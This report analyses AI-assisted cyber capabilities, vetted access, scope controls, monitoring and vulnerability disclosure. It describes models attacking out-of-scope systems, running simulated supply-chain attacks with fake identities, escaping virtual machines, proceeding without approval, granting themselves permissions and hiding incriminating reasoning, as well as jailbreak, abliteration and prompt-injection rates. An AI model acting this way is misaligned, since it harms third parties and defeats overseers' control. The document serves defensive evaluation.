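| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This estimate understates the lag of DeepSeek's model on the range, which was longer than seven months because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the strongest models even when it was new. AISI gave the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6.

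Open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can tolerate many failures may prefer a cheaper model if it sometimes succeeds.

How far open models lag behind leading American models depends heavily on the task. Two security companies found GLM-5.2 level with the American models at discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But Kimi K3, a stronger open model announced in July, was well behind at writing exploits. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of about 76 per cent for the leading American models.

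GLM-5.3 followed in August. In a study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview and concluded that open models of that class "have now arrived". On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder internal test of 100 tasks, the totals were 4 and 6. Both differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

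Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model combined several such flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine so that a malicious web page could read any file on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an exploit from two known flaws for $20.40, using eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention.

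Other results suggest that "Mythos-like" overstates GLM-5.3's ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 about level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Figures published by Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, also suggest a gap. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of the newer Mythos 5 at reproducing flaws on CyberGym but completed 130 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, against 247 for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview had solved 157 in two hours when Wang and colleagues tested it. The testers and settings differed, but the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is hard to reconcile with near equality.

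Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that the company sells closed models, is considering a stock market listing and has called for regulation. Z.ai also has an interest in making its model look strong, so its weaker exploit results are more believable.

The evidence on GLM-5.3's safeguards is less disputed. Telling it to play an autonomous attacker got past its refusals 64 per cent of the time, and writing the start of its reasoning for it worked 92 per cent of the time. Anyone with the weights can also alter them to remove most of the tendency to refuse, a technique known as abliteration. After abliteration, GLM-5.3 refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests. The full model needs a lot of computing power, so a lone criminal may struggle to run it, but a state or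 a well-funded gang would not.

Much smaller models can do part of the work of finding vulnerabilities. In April, AISLE gave several of them code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and they recognised much of what Mythos Preview had found, including the FreeBSD flaw. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, while Mythos Preview had to search hundreds of files. An attacker could write a harness that feeds code to a small model piece by piece, but would then have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

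Attackers can now get much of the ability to find flaws, and some of the ability to write exploits, from models that no developer controls. The best restricted models are better at writing exploits, and closed models still have a clear lead in complete attacks on defended networks.

### Whom vetting keeps out

Vetting can work well even if it excludes more defenders than attackers, so it should be judged by its effect on harm rather than by how many of each it rejects. Suppose 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers apply for access, and a check rejects 10 per cent of the defenders and 90 per cent of the attackers. It turns away 1,000 defenders and only 90 attackers. That may still reduce overall harm if each attacker would have done a great deal of damage and most of the rejected defenders have other tools.

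Outsiders cannot check how many attackers the real schemes reject. Justicz told TechCrunch that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. A criminal with a stolen licence could try the same, though OpenAI would still have a name and an account it could close.

Defenders' losses are better documented. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that its blocks would create friction for legitimate researchers (Fortune, 2026). In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates across the leading models. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch's interviews with researchers, reports that vetted users could send the same request on different days and get a full answer, a cautious one or a refusal. An employee of a smartphone-component maker that had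 no special access found that the model stopped as soon as it recognised a security task.

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, pointed out that it is hard to confirm how dangerous a flaw is without trying to exploit it, as the FreeBSD case showed. If an AI tool refuses to attempt the exploit, the defender is left unsure how urgent the repair is.

OpenAI's measurements support the complaint that the lower tier, Blue, adds little for this sort of work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 per cent of advanced security requests with Blue access and 1.5 per cent with ordinary access. The requests included exploit chains and ways around login checks, which OpenAI intends for its Red tier. Blue can still be useful for finding flaws, since Justicz found his with it, though he complained that OpenAI had since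 "nerfed" the tier and made it worse at this task.

OpenAI responded to complaints about refusals with GPT-5.6 Cyber, which completed nearly all of these requests, compared with 57.3 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. But the new model is available only in Red, so it does not help individuals.

Some researchers have moved to open models. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as GLM. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, which buys and sells exploits, said that his colleagues look for flaws with local models for a different reason, so that valuable findings never leave their own systems. Other researchers hardly notice the filters because they use AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code.

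The harm from excluding defenders is clearest during an emergency. In ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during their own incident, and that Daybreak Blue would close this gap. However, it closes the gap only for organisations approved before an attack begins. Although quick for an ordinary purchase, Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access decisions is slow for a company with an intruder in its network.

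Restricted access can put unpaid maintainers and small firms at a disadvantage. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies with security budgets, while the open-source projects they depend on receive more and more findings from other people's tools. A maintainer whose code runs on millions of servers may still lack the documents that the higher tiers require. Cost is an obstacle even for those who get access. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and model use to find several exploits.

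Developers have offered several kinds of help. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic gave Project Glasswing members $100 million in Mythos credits and donated $4 million to open-source security. OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help maintainers with repairs, and has a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for public agencies and essential services with limited resources. It also says it wants to extend Daybreak to independent researchers and open-source maintainers.

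Most of this money goes to established organisations, but a maintainer may not need an account if someone else searches their code well. OpenAI now searches open-source code at its own expense, and its search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, according to Fernholz. An unpaid maintainer may find a confirmed report with a tested patch more useful than access to the model that produced it.

### Whether defenders use the time

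Anthropic's case for Glasswing depends most on what defenders did with their head start, which lasted roughly from April to August 2026 if GLM-5.3 ended it. Fasano and colleagues cite the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that partners found in important software. Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone fixes it, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the partners have also used Mythos Preview to write patches.

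Better evidence would be the share of serious findings for which maintainers released a fix, and users installed it, before attackers had a model able to find the same flaws. A tester could also run GLM-5.3 on the April and August versions of the same programs. If defenders used the time well, the model should find far fewer exploitable flaws in the later versions. Running the same comparison on programs outside Glasswing would help separate the effect of the head start from that of ordinary maintenance.

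The available results show that plenty of flaws were still left for an attacker to find. In September Anthropic's researchers, working with GLM-5.3, found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices. In November OpenAI reported 81 serious Firefox flaws that earlier AI testing had missed, even though Mozilla had been working with Anthropic's models since before April. Defenders did not necessarily waste the time, because the same software might have held many more flaws without their work.

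Fernholz reports that many defenders feel the AI companies have given them more work than they have people to do. If so, adding maintainers would help more than a longer head start, and a restricted model that keeps producing reports could add to the backlog of unfixed bugs.

A developer can also restrict a model temporarily. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, then published them. Once the weights are public, all defenders have equal access to them, but nobody can exclude attackers.

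### How marginal risk changes

Marginal risk is the harm a tool adds beyond what attackers can already do by other means. It is the right measure of what restricting the tool can prevent, and it can fall even while overall risk rises.

Suppose attackers using the best open model break into 150 companies a year, and would break into 200 if they could also use a certain restricted tool. The tool's marginal risk is 50 break-ins a year. Then someone releases a better open model, and attackers use it to break into 190 companies a year. The restricted tool's marginal risk falls to 10, even though attackers now break into 40 more companies a year than before.

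The restriction also does harm by excluding some defenders. If they would have prevented 20 break-ins with the tool, the restriction prevents a net 30 break-ins at first. After the open release, it would cause a net 10 if the excluded defenders cannot use the new open model. If they can, and lacking the restricted tool then leads to only 5 additional break-ins, the restriction still prevents a net 5. Better open models therefore reduce both the benefit and the harm of a restriction, and the net effect depends on which falls faster.

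These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Still, the test results suggest that the case for restricting access depends on the task. Restricting tools that find flaws now prevents little harm, because open models are nearly as good at it, and it hinders defenders, who need these tools every day. The case for restricting exploit writing and complete attacks is stronger. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, while Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent. If open models remain several months behind, the case for restricting today's restricted models will weaken during 2027, though a newer generation may have a fresh lead.

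Restricting a model too tightly is also easier to correct than releasing it too widely. A company can relax its rules the next day, but, as AISI points out, nobody can recall published weights. When the marginal risk of a new model is uncertain, this is a reason to start with limited access and widen it as evidence comes in.

### What this means for a buyer

A vendor might argue that its access controls hardly matter because any criminal can download GLM-5.3. The buyer can test this claim for the product's general abilities by asking how the product and the best open model perform on the same tasks with the same time and budget. If the product is much better at writing exploits, a criminal would benefit from gaining access to it. The buyer should repeat the comparison when a stronger open model comes out.

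A vendor needs strong logins, quick revocation and protected records even if its model is no better than a free one. Someone who takes over a tester's account may also get the company's source code, saved passwords and a connection to its internal network, none of which comes with a downloaded model. Leaked findings are even worse. With an open model, an attacker might need days to find a flaw in the buyer's payment system, but a stolen report gives its location and perhaps a working exploit.

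Attackers can use open models to search the buyer's public software without the vendor's permission, so the buyer should assume they have a capable model and install patches faster. It should apply in advance for any special access it might need in an emergency, and keep a tested open model on its own machines in case the approved one refuses a request.

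## Keeping the tool to authorised targets

A vetted customer's tool can still attack the wrong computer. Vetting establishes who may use the tool, but whether the tool may take a particular step depends on who owns the affected system and what that owner has agreed to. OpenAI made the same distinction when it classified Astra as Critical, listing malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself as separate routes to severe harm.

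Approval can make the second route more likely. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue removes the system-level filters that screen security requests. Those filters would also stop some attacks on the wrong target, so an approved buyer depends more than an ordinary user on the controls around the tool.

### Authorised scope in hard cases

Authorised scope covers actions as well as systems, because a tool can do a forbidden thing to a permitted system.

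Suppose a buyer runs its website on a cloud provider's computers, which it shares with other customers. The buyer can permit attacks on its own website and account settings, but not on the software that separates customers from one another, because that software belongs to the provider and also protects its other customers. If the tool detects a possible flaw in that software, it must stop before trying to exploit it, unless the provider's testing rules allow the attempt. The buyer can still report the possible flaw to the provider.

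A supplier's server can be just as easy to reach. For example, a retailer's network might have a permanent connection to its payroll company. If the tool finds a saved password for the payroll server on one of the retailer's machines, finding it may be within scope because the retailer owns that machine, but logging in to the payroll server is not. Logging in would need the payroll company's explicit permission, which a contract to use its service does not give.

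Models do act outside their authorisation. In a simulation based on its staff's coding work, OpenAI asked the model Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages in Slack, a workplace chat program. The request covered debugging, but nobody had authorised Astra to use the token.

With medical and power equipment, the owner's permission may not be enough. A hospital can authorise a test of its infusion pumps, but a proof that crashes a pump could injure a patient who did not consent to the test, so the scope should exclude such a crash. Anthropic prohibits physical-world damage in every access tier. The tester can move the proof to a spare device or a simulation, as the security company Dragos did when it used a model on a mock power plant. Help Net Security reports that the model found two zero-days there in software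 that manages data for protective relays, the devices that cut power when a fault occurs. If no copy exists, the buyer may have to accept a report of a probable flaw without an exploit to confirm it.

A buyer can freely attack its own copy of an open-source program, but the project's public repository and its maintainers' accounts belong to other people.

A written scope should therefore identify each system by address or account, state which actions the tool may take on it, give start and end times, and name the person who authorised the test. It should also state whether the tool may use the internet, and for what. Buyers can easily forget this last item, and leaving it out contributed to one of the incidents of 2026.

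### How models left their scope in 2026

OpenAI's agents had to break out of an internal test before they could attack Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says difficult ExploitGym problems were central to the incident. The agents struggled to solve these problems honestly.

In other cases the test environment did little to contain the model. The testing firm Irregular ran a hacking contest for OpenAI models and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. OpenAI explained in August that a model attacked the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation, and then found and used credentials for operating it. The site had a basic security weakness, so the attack needed no zero-day.

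Anthropic had a similar failure. Its models got into three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left an outside company's testing environment open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's August statement says that Irregular reported related incidents involving other labs in the same environment. The statement does not name those labs, but Meta and Google also had cases involving Irregular.

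AISI's incident had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It told them which simulated networks to attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but it did not explain what they could do on the open internet. AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of its 122 runs of the challenge. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The software developer Simon Willison thought this "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had also switched off the model developers' cyber filters.

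Clearer instructions might have helped AISI, but Irregular's models already had an instruction that should have kept them offline, and it was false. A buyer has to check what the tool has been told and whether the network matches that description.

### The honeypot test

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built ExploitGym Honeypot to test whether a model stays on its assigned target. The test uses some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, on which honest attempts nearly always fail. OpenAI hides a second copy of the answer in a service in the surrounding test system. Breaking into that service is about as hard as solving one of the easier tasks. The service is not an authorised target, so a well-behaved model should leave it alone however often its honest attempts fail.

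At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4 per cent of runs. OpenAI recorded no such attacks by Astra, which solved the assigned task legitimately 1.3 per cent of the time. In OpenAI's later tests of its specialised models, GPT-5.6 Cyber left its scope in 5.51 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 per cent, and never when it was also given OpenAI's deployment safety instructions, Help Net Security reports.

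The improvement from one Cyber model to the next is large, but 0.07 per cent is not negligible for a tool that runs all day. If each run has a probability *p* of leaving its scope and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.0007 and *n* = 1,000, the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − 0.9993^1000, or about 50 per cent. At GPT-5.6 Cyber's rate, the chance would pass 50 per cent on the thirteenth run. To keep it below 5 per cent over 1,000 runs, the rate would have to be no more than about 1 in 20,000.

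The rate itself is also uncertain. The smallest test that could produce a figure of 0.07 per cent has a single breach in roughly 1,400 runs. For a test of that size, the Wilson interval for the true rate would be about 0.01 to 0.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 runs could be anywhere from about 12 to 98 per cent. A larger test would narrow this range, so the buyer should ask how many runs the test included. The perfect score with safety instructions is uncertain too, because no breaches in 1,400 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 per cent.

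### Supply-chain attacks in simulation

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on, so the damage can reach everyone who installs it. AISI tested whether models would do this without being asked. It gave them a difficult security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated every response, so no attack could reach a real system.

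Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects outside its scope and invented identities to deceive their developers. It also used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

Published rates for this behaviour differ. OpenAI's system card reports it in 60 of 499 samples (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access. Each sample is one run, not necessarily a different challenge. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Help Net Security, reporting on AISI's later publication, writes that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

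The two figures describe different sets of runs, since no whole number out of 499 rounds to 29.2 per cent. The scenarios, the instructions or the version of Astra probably differed. A different definition of an attack would not explain the gap, because the higher figure counts completed attacks, which should be rarer than malicious actions in general. AISI also examined a subset of runs that were more likely to draw out the behaviour, and the higher rate may come from a similar subset, though neither account confirms this. A vendor that quotes the lower figure should be able to say what the instructions were.

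A sentence about the internet cut breaches by about 97 per cent, from 60 to 2, which is useful to buyers whichever rate is the better estimate. But at a rate of 2 in 500, 1,000 independent runs would almost certainly include at least one breach.

### Why a test rate may not carry over

Astra never touched the honeypot, yet it attacked outsiders in AISI's simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than Astra on the honeypot but better in the simulation. Ability may explain part of this reversal, because a weaker model may start a supply-chain attack and fail to finish it. Still, a good result on one test of scope does not guarantee a good result on another. GPT-6 Cyber is a retrained version of Astra, so a buyer should not treat its honeypot score as a general breach rate.

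Both tests could overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the testers chose frustrating tasks and switched off safeguards that a customer's tool would normally have. They could also understate it, because the honeypot covers only two planted services, and a product that works on a large network for a week has many more opportunities to breach its limits than a model does in one test run. Runs may not be independent either. If one kind of task provokes most of the breaches, a buyer may see none or many, depending on how often they set that task.

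Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. The result would matter less for real networks if Astra attacked only when it correctly judged that its target was simulated. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope, and in Irregular's test an OpenAI model apparently made the same mistake about a real website.

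OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work is closer to everyday conditions. Across 54,218 tasks, monitoring flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval or working around security controls. However, most of the tasks were ordinary engineering, and a tool told to break into systems may behave differently.

### Controls the buyer can check

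No test can establish that a model will stay in scope, so the buyer needs controls that work even when the model selects an unauthorised target.

An isolated environment confines the tool to a set of machines with no route to anything else. The buyer should test the isolation by trying to connect out from inside it, before the tool starts and again after every change to the network. Irregular wrongly believed its environment was offline, and a misconfigured router on AISI's Zero Energy range gave the models more access than AISI intended. Isolation can also fail under attack. Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models escaped from virtual machines (simulated computers running inside a real one) and ran code on the host computers. The host should therefore have no stored passwords, connections to live systems or data from other customers.

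An agent in a sealed environment may still learn more than the environment's owner expects. In the spring, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

Outbound network limits control which addresses the tool can contact. Anthropic requires organisations with Red Team Access to attest that they have such limits, and a buyer can ask a testing firm to demonstrate them. OpenAI's address list for GPT-6 Cyber restricts where requests to the model come from, not which computers the tool attacks, so it can't replace outbound limits.

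AISI allowed internet access because tools often need to download other software. A buyer can instead provide an internal store of approved packages, but the tool can then reach that store and must not attack it. One of the services in OpenAI's honeypot test was a package store of this kind, so the buyer should give the tool read-only access and watch for attempts to do anything else.

The list of targets needs to be enforced outside the model, by a system such as a firewall or proxy, which can block network connections whatever the model does. If the list exists only in the prompt, the model has to follow it correctly every time. Outside enforcement also helps when a vulnerability-research tool reads web pages, code and files written by strangers, any of which may contain instructions meant to redirect it. The security firm Gray Swan tested this with known attacks and estimated that at least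 one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5 per cent of cases, down from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The list should use verified addresses, because a name can belong to someone else, as it did in Irregular's contest. Even then, a firewall cannot distinguish a harmless check of a hospital pump from one that crashes it, and it cannot always separate two customers who share a cloud address.

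Risky steps need a person's approval, including the first use of a discovered password, running an exploit on a live system and changing anything that another organisation relies on. In AISI's simulation, Astra tried to ask for permission in 81 per cent of the runs examined, but received only automated replies telling it to use its best judgement. In 27 per cent it went ahead anyway, in some cases after recognising that the reply was automated. A product should treat silence or an automatic answer as a refusal. The buyer can check this during a pilot by requesting a risky step, leaving the tool's approval request unanswered and seeing whether it waits.

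The tool must not control its own approval settings. In one of OpenAI's coding simulations, Astra set up an hourly helper, gave it every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions, though the task did not require this. Some products use a second AI model to review commands. This can reduce how many questions people have to answer, but the buyer should not count it as human approval. In OpenAI's tests of how models react when such a reviewer refuses a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

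Requiring human approval slows the tool down. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, and a tool that stops for approval at midnight may do nothing until morning. If it requests approval too often, people will start to approve without reading. The buyer can approve routine steps in advance on an isolated copy, so that its staff can concentrate on requests involving live systems.

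Logs should record every command, connection and approval, as well as who started the run, and should be stored where the tool cannot change them. A summary written by the model is a poor substitute, because models sometimes misreport their work. OpenAI also monitors the model's written reasoning, but its *Safety overview* (2026) warns that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Network records do not depend on what the model writes. AISI discovered its incident because security monitoring detected unusual data transfers.

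AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it on 28 July. But the evaluation had started on 25 July, so the activity may have gone undetected for up to three days. A buyer should ask a vendor how long it takes to detect a breach as well as to stop one.

A stop procedure has to name the people who can use it at any hour, and it has to cover what the model has done outside the conversation. By the time AISI acted, GPT-5.6 Sol had registered accounts with outside services and made a server reachable from the public internet. Stopping a run therefore includes ending its background programs, cancelling any credentials it used and removing whatever it left elsewhere. The buyer may also have to notify the people affected. A vendor can demonstrate the procedure on a harmless run while the buyer times it.

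### Monitoring and confidentiality

The buyer's controls work for mistakes the buyer wants to catch, but they are less useful against a dishonest administrator or a thief who has taken over the account. This is one reason developers want to monitor use themselves. OpenAI runs automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour on all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

A developer needs records of prompts and outputs to investigate misuse. Records from a vulnerability-research tool may contain the buyer's private code, passwords and unpatched flaws with working exploits. Under zero data retention, the developer keeps no such records, so nobody can steal them from it. But some misuse is then harder to detect, especially when each request looks innocent and only the sequence is suspicious.

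By default, Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program. An organisation that already has an exemption for Claude Fable or Mythos models can take part with zero data retention, but only for internal use. This rules out constrained products and apparently managed services, since both count as external use. If a vendor promises both verified access to Claude and zero retention by Anthropic, the buyer should ask to see Anthropic's written agreement.

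Anthropic is planning a middle option called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure that they control. In October it was still taking registrations of interest. Anthropic's staff may still be able to read some of the data under this arrangement. The programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, and Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support that review. Bedrock customers without an exemption have to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which suggests that it will make some form of review possible. A buyer should ask who could read flagged material, and whether the buyer would know if someone did.

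OpenAI handles approval and retention separately, so Daybreak customers do not automatically get zero data retention. A project with zero retention must also set up Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI counts this processing among the model's safeguards, so data can still be examined under zero retention. The buyer should find out what the processing looks for, whether a person ever sees the results, and what OpenAI keeps afterwards.

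Neither company's arrangement covers the tool vendor's own records. A vendor can truthfully advertise zero data retention by the model developer while keeping every finding in its own database for years. The buyer needs the vendor to explain separately how it stores findings, who can access them and when it deletes them.

The buyer also has a reason to undervalue monitoring, because it bears most of the harm if its records leak, while other people bear much of the harm if someone misuses its tool. Zero retention is easier to justify when a few named people examine the buyer's own code in an isolated environment and the buyer keeps full logs than when many people can point the tool at live networks. If the buyer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer monitors its use, so the buyer should have someone other than the tool's users review the logs.

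## Disclosing the vulnerabilities the tool finds

A tool that stays on its authorised targets still finds flaws that endanger other people, because much of the code on a buyer's network comes from suppliers and open-source projects. The people who can fix that code need to learn of a flaw before attackers do. The usual method is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, also known as responsible disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw to them privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. A vendor may sell a tool that produces hundreds of findings and leave all the disclosure work to the buyer, so an assessment should establish which parts of it each will handle.

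### From a finding to a published fix

The finder first validates the flaw by reproducing it on a separate copy of the software, checking both that the proof of concept works and which flaw it triggers. In an early run of OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, agents claimed 200 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. Human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different zero-day from the one assigned, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). A maintainer who received such a report might patch the flaw it described and leave open the one the exploit used.

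Severity ratings also need checking, because maintainers usually fix the most serious flaws first. By May 2026, reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that 90.6 per cent of these findings were real, but only 62.4 per cent merited either rating. The company's April sample of 198 reports had shown better results.

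Next the finder removes duplicates. OpenAI's agents wrote 1,169 working exploits for Linux, but many relied on the same flaws, and grouping them left 948 distinct ones. The finder should also search the project's recent reports and code changes, in case someone else has already reported or fixed the flaw.

The vendor then has to find out who maintains the flawed code. A flaw in a shared library may appear in fifty products, and the vendor should tell the library's maintainers, since their fix can reach all fifty. The report goes to a private security contact. In October 2026 Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which collects flaws from researchers and reports them, sent several unpatched Linux flaws to the public kernel mailing list instead, apparently by mistake. *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List*, published by Phoronix, lists two with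 a severity of 9.0 out of 10. The patch for one of them had been waiting for a later version of Linux.

A useful report gives the affected versions, proof of the flaw, its likely impact and, where possible, a proposed patch. The finder and the maintainer agree on a publication date. The maintainer writes or adapts the patch, tests it and releases it. One of them then publishes an advisory, normally with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.

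Users remain exposed until they install the patch. OpenAI warns that if an operating system lacks the latest patches, a well-resourced attacker with any ordinary account on it should be treated as having full control. The buyer will be among the exposed users for most of the flaws that other people's tools find.

### Full disclosure, silent patches and sale

In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, whether or not a patch exists. Its supporters argue that users can then protect themselves and that the maker can't ignore the problem. But attackers get the details on the same day as the maker. Full disclosure is easiest to defend when the maker has ignored private reports and users can protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature.

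A silent patch fixes a flaw without any public notice. Anthropic has found that some open-source maintainers patch flaws it reports this way. They may want to avoid alerting attackers, or may lack time to write an advisory. But a skilled attacker may recognise the flaw from the code change, while ordinary users see no reason to update quickly. A buyer who relies on advisories to decide what to install will miss such fixes.

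A finder can also sell a flaw. Some sales fit with coordinated disclosure because a reward scheme or hacking contest can pass the flaw to the software's maker. But a customer who wants to use the flaw in attacks needs it to stay unpatched. The contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN have paid $20,000 and $70,000, respectively, for the kind of Linux exploit that OpenAI's system produced at an average cost of $1,279. A seller with 948 such exploits would probably not get those prices for each, but the margin is large enough to tempt an employee with access to a tool's reports. The tool's buyer should require a contract term that forbids the vendor to sell findings, or to use them for anything except repair, without permission.

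### Standards and the developers' deadlines

Two international standards describe the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a product's maker communicates with outsiders, including how it receives reports and what its advisories contain. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the maker internally investigates and fixes a reported flaw. Both are mainly for companies that receive reports about their own products. A tool vendor that follows them may handle flaws in its own tool well but have no plan for those the tool finds in other people's software.

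By industry convention, a finder publishes a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic has followed this convention, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter periods for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The company aims to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45 days, or when a patch is released if that comes first. It generally withholds the full technical details until 30 days after the patch.

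The table applies the new policy to a high-severity flaw that Anthropic reports on 1 February 2027 and that nobody has patched.

| Date | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|
| 16 February | Bring in an outside coordinator, if the maintainer has not replied |
| 3 March | Share details publicly |
| 17 March | Share details publicly, if it has granted a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress |
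| 2 May | Share details publicly, if the old 90-day limit had still applied |

If the maintainer released a patch on 20 February, Anthropic could share details that day and, from 22 March, the full technical account. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or other protection within seven days, with a possible seven-day extension.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced a policy with no fixed deadline by default, on the grounds that its models would find more, and more complex, flaws that might need longer collaboration. The company reports flaws privately first but keeps the right to publish them, for instance when it sees a public interest in doing so. Having no fixed deadline is easier on maintainers, but users can't predict when they will hear about an unfixed flaw.

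A disclosure deadline is useful only if the finder meets it. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, called Anthropic's earlier policy contradictory and counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit but that Anthropic had not disclosed. A vendor may have good reasons to wait, but it should record them.

Both policies cover vulnerabilities that the developers themselves find, and do not bind a customer or tool vendor that uses the same models. If a vendor tells a buyer that it "follows Anthropic's policy", the buyer should get that promise into the contract, along with the policy version and the name of whoever sends the reports.

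### Who reports in four cases

When a flaw is in the buyer's own code and only the buyer runs that code, the buyer usually has nobody outside to tell. It fixes the flaw and checks whether anyone has already exploited it. If customers also run the code, the buyer, as its maker, has to send them a patch and an advisory. Flaws tend to be fixed fastest when they are in the buyer's own code. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this speed largely to firms fixing code they control.

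The buyer should normally report a flaw in a supplier's product to that supplier, because the buyer has the evidence and a contract with the supplier. It should first check that its licence permits the testing. If the tool vendor sees the same flaw at twenty customers, it may be better placed to report it, since one good report is easier to handle than twenty partial ones. The vendor would need those customers' consent, so the buyer's contract with the vendor should say in advance who reports flaws and whether the vendor may name the buyer.

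Open-source maintainers have no obligation to the buyer, and many are volunteers. The buyer still has good reason to report vulnerabilities to them, preferably with a tested patch. If the buyer fixes only its own copy, other users stay exposed and it has to repeat the fix with each new version. If the maintainers don't respond, a national incident response team or another coordinator can look for someone able to act.

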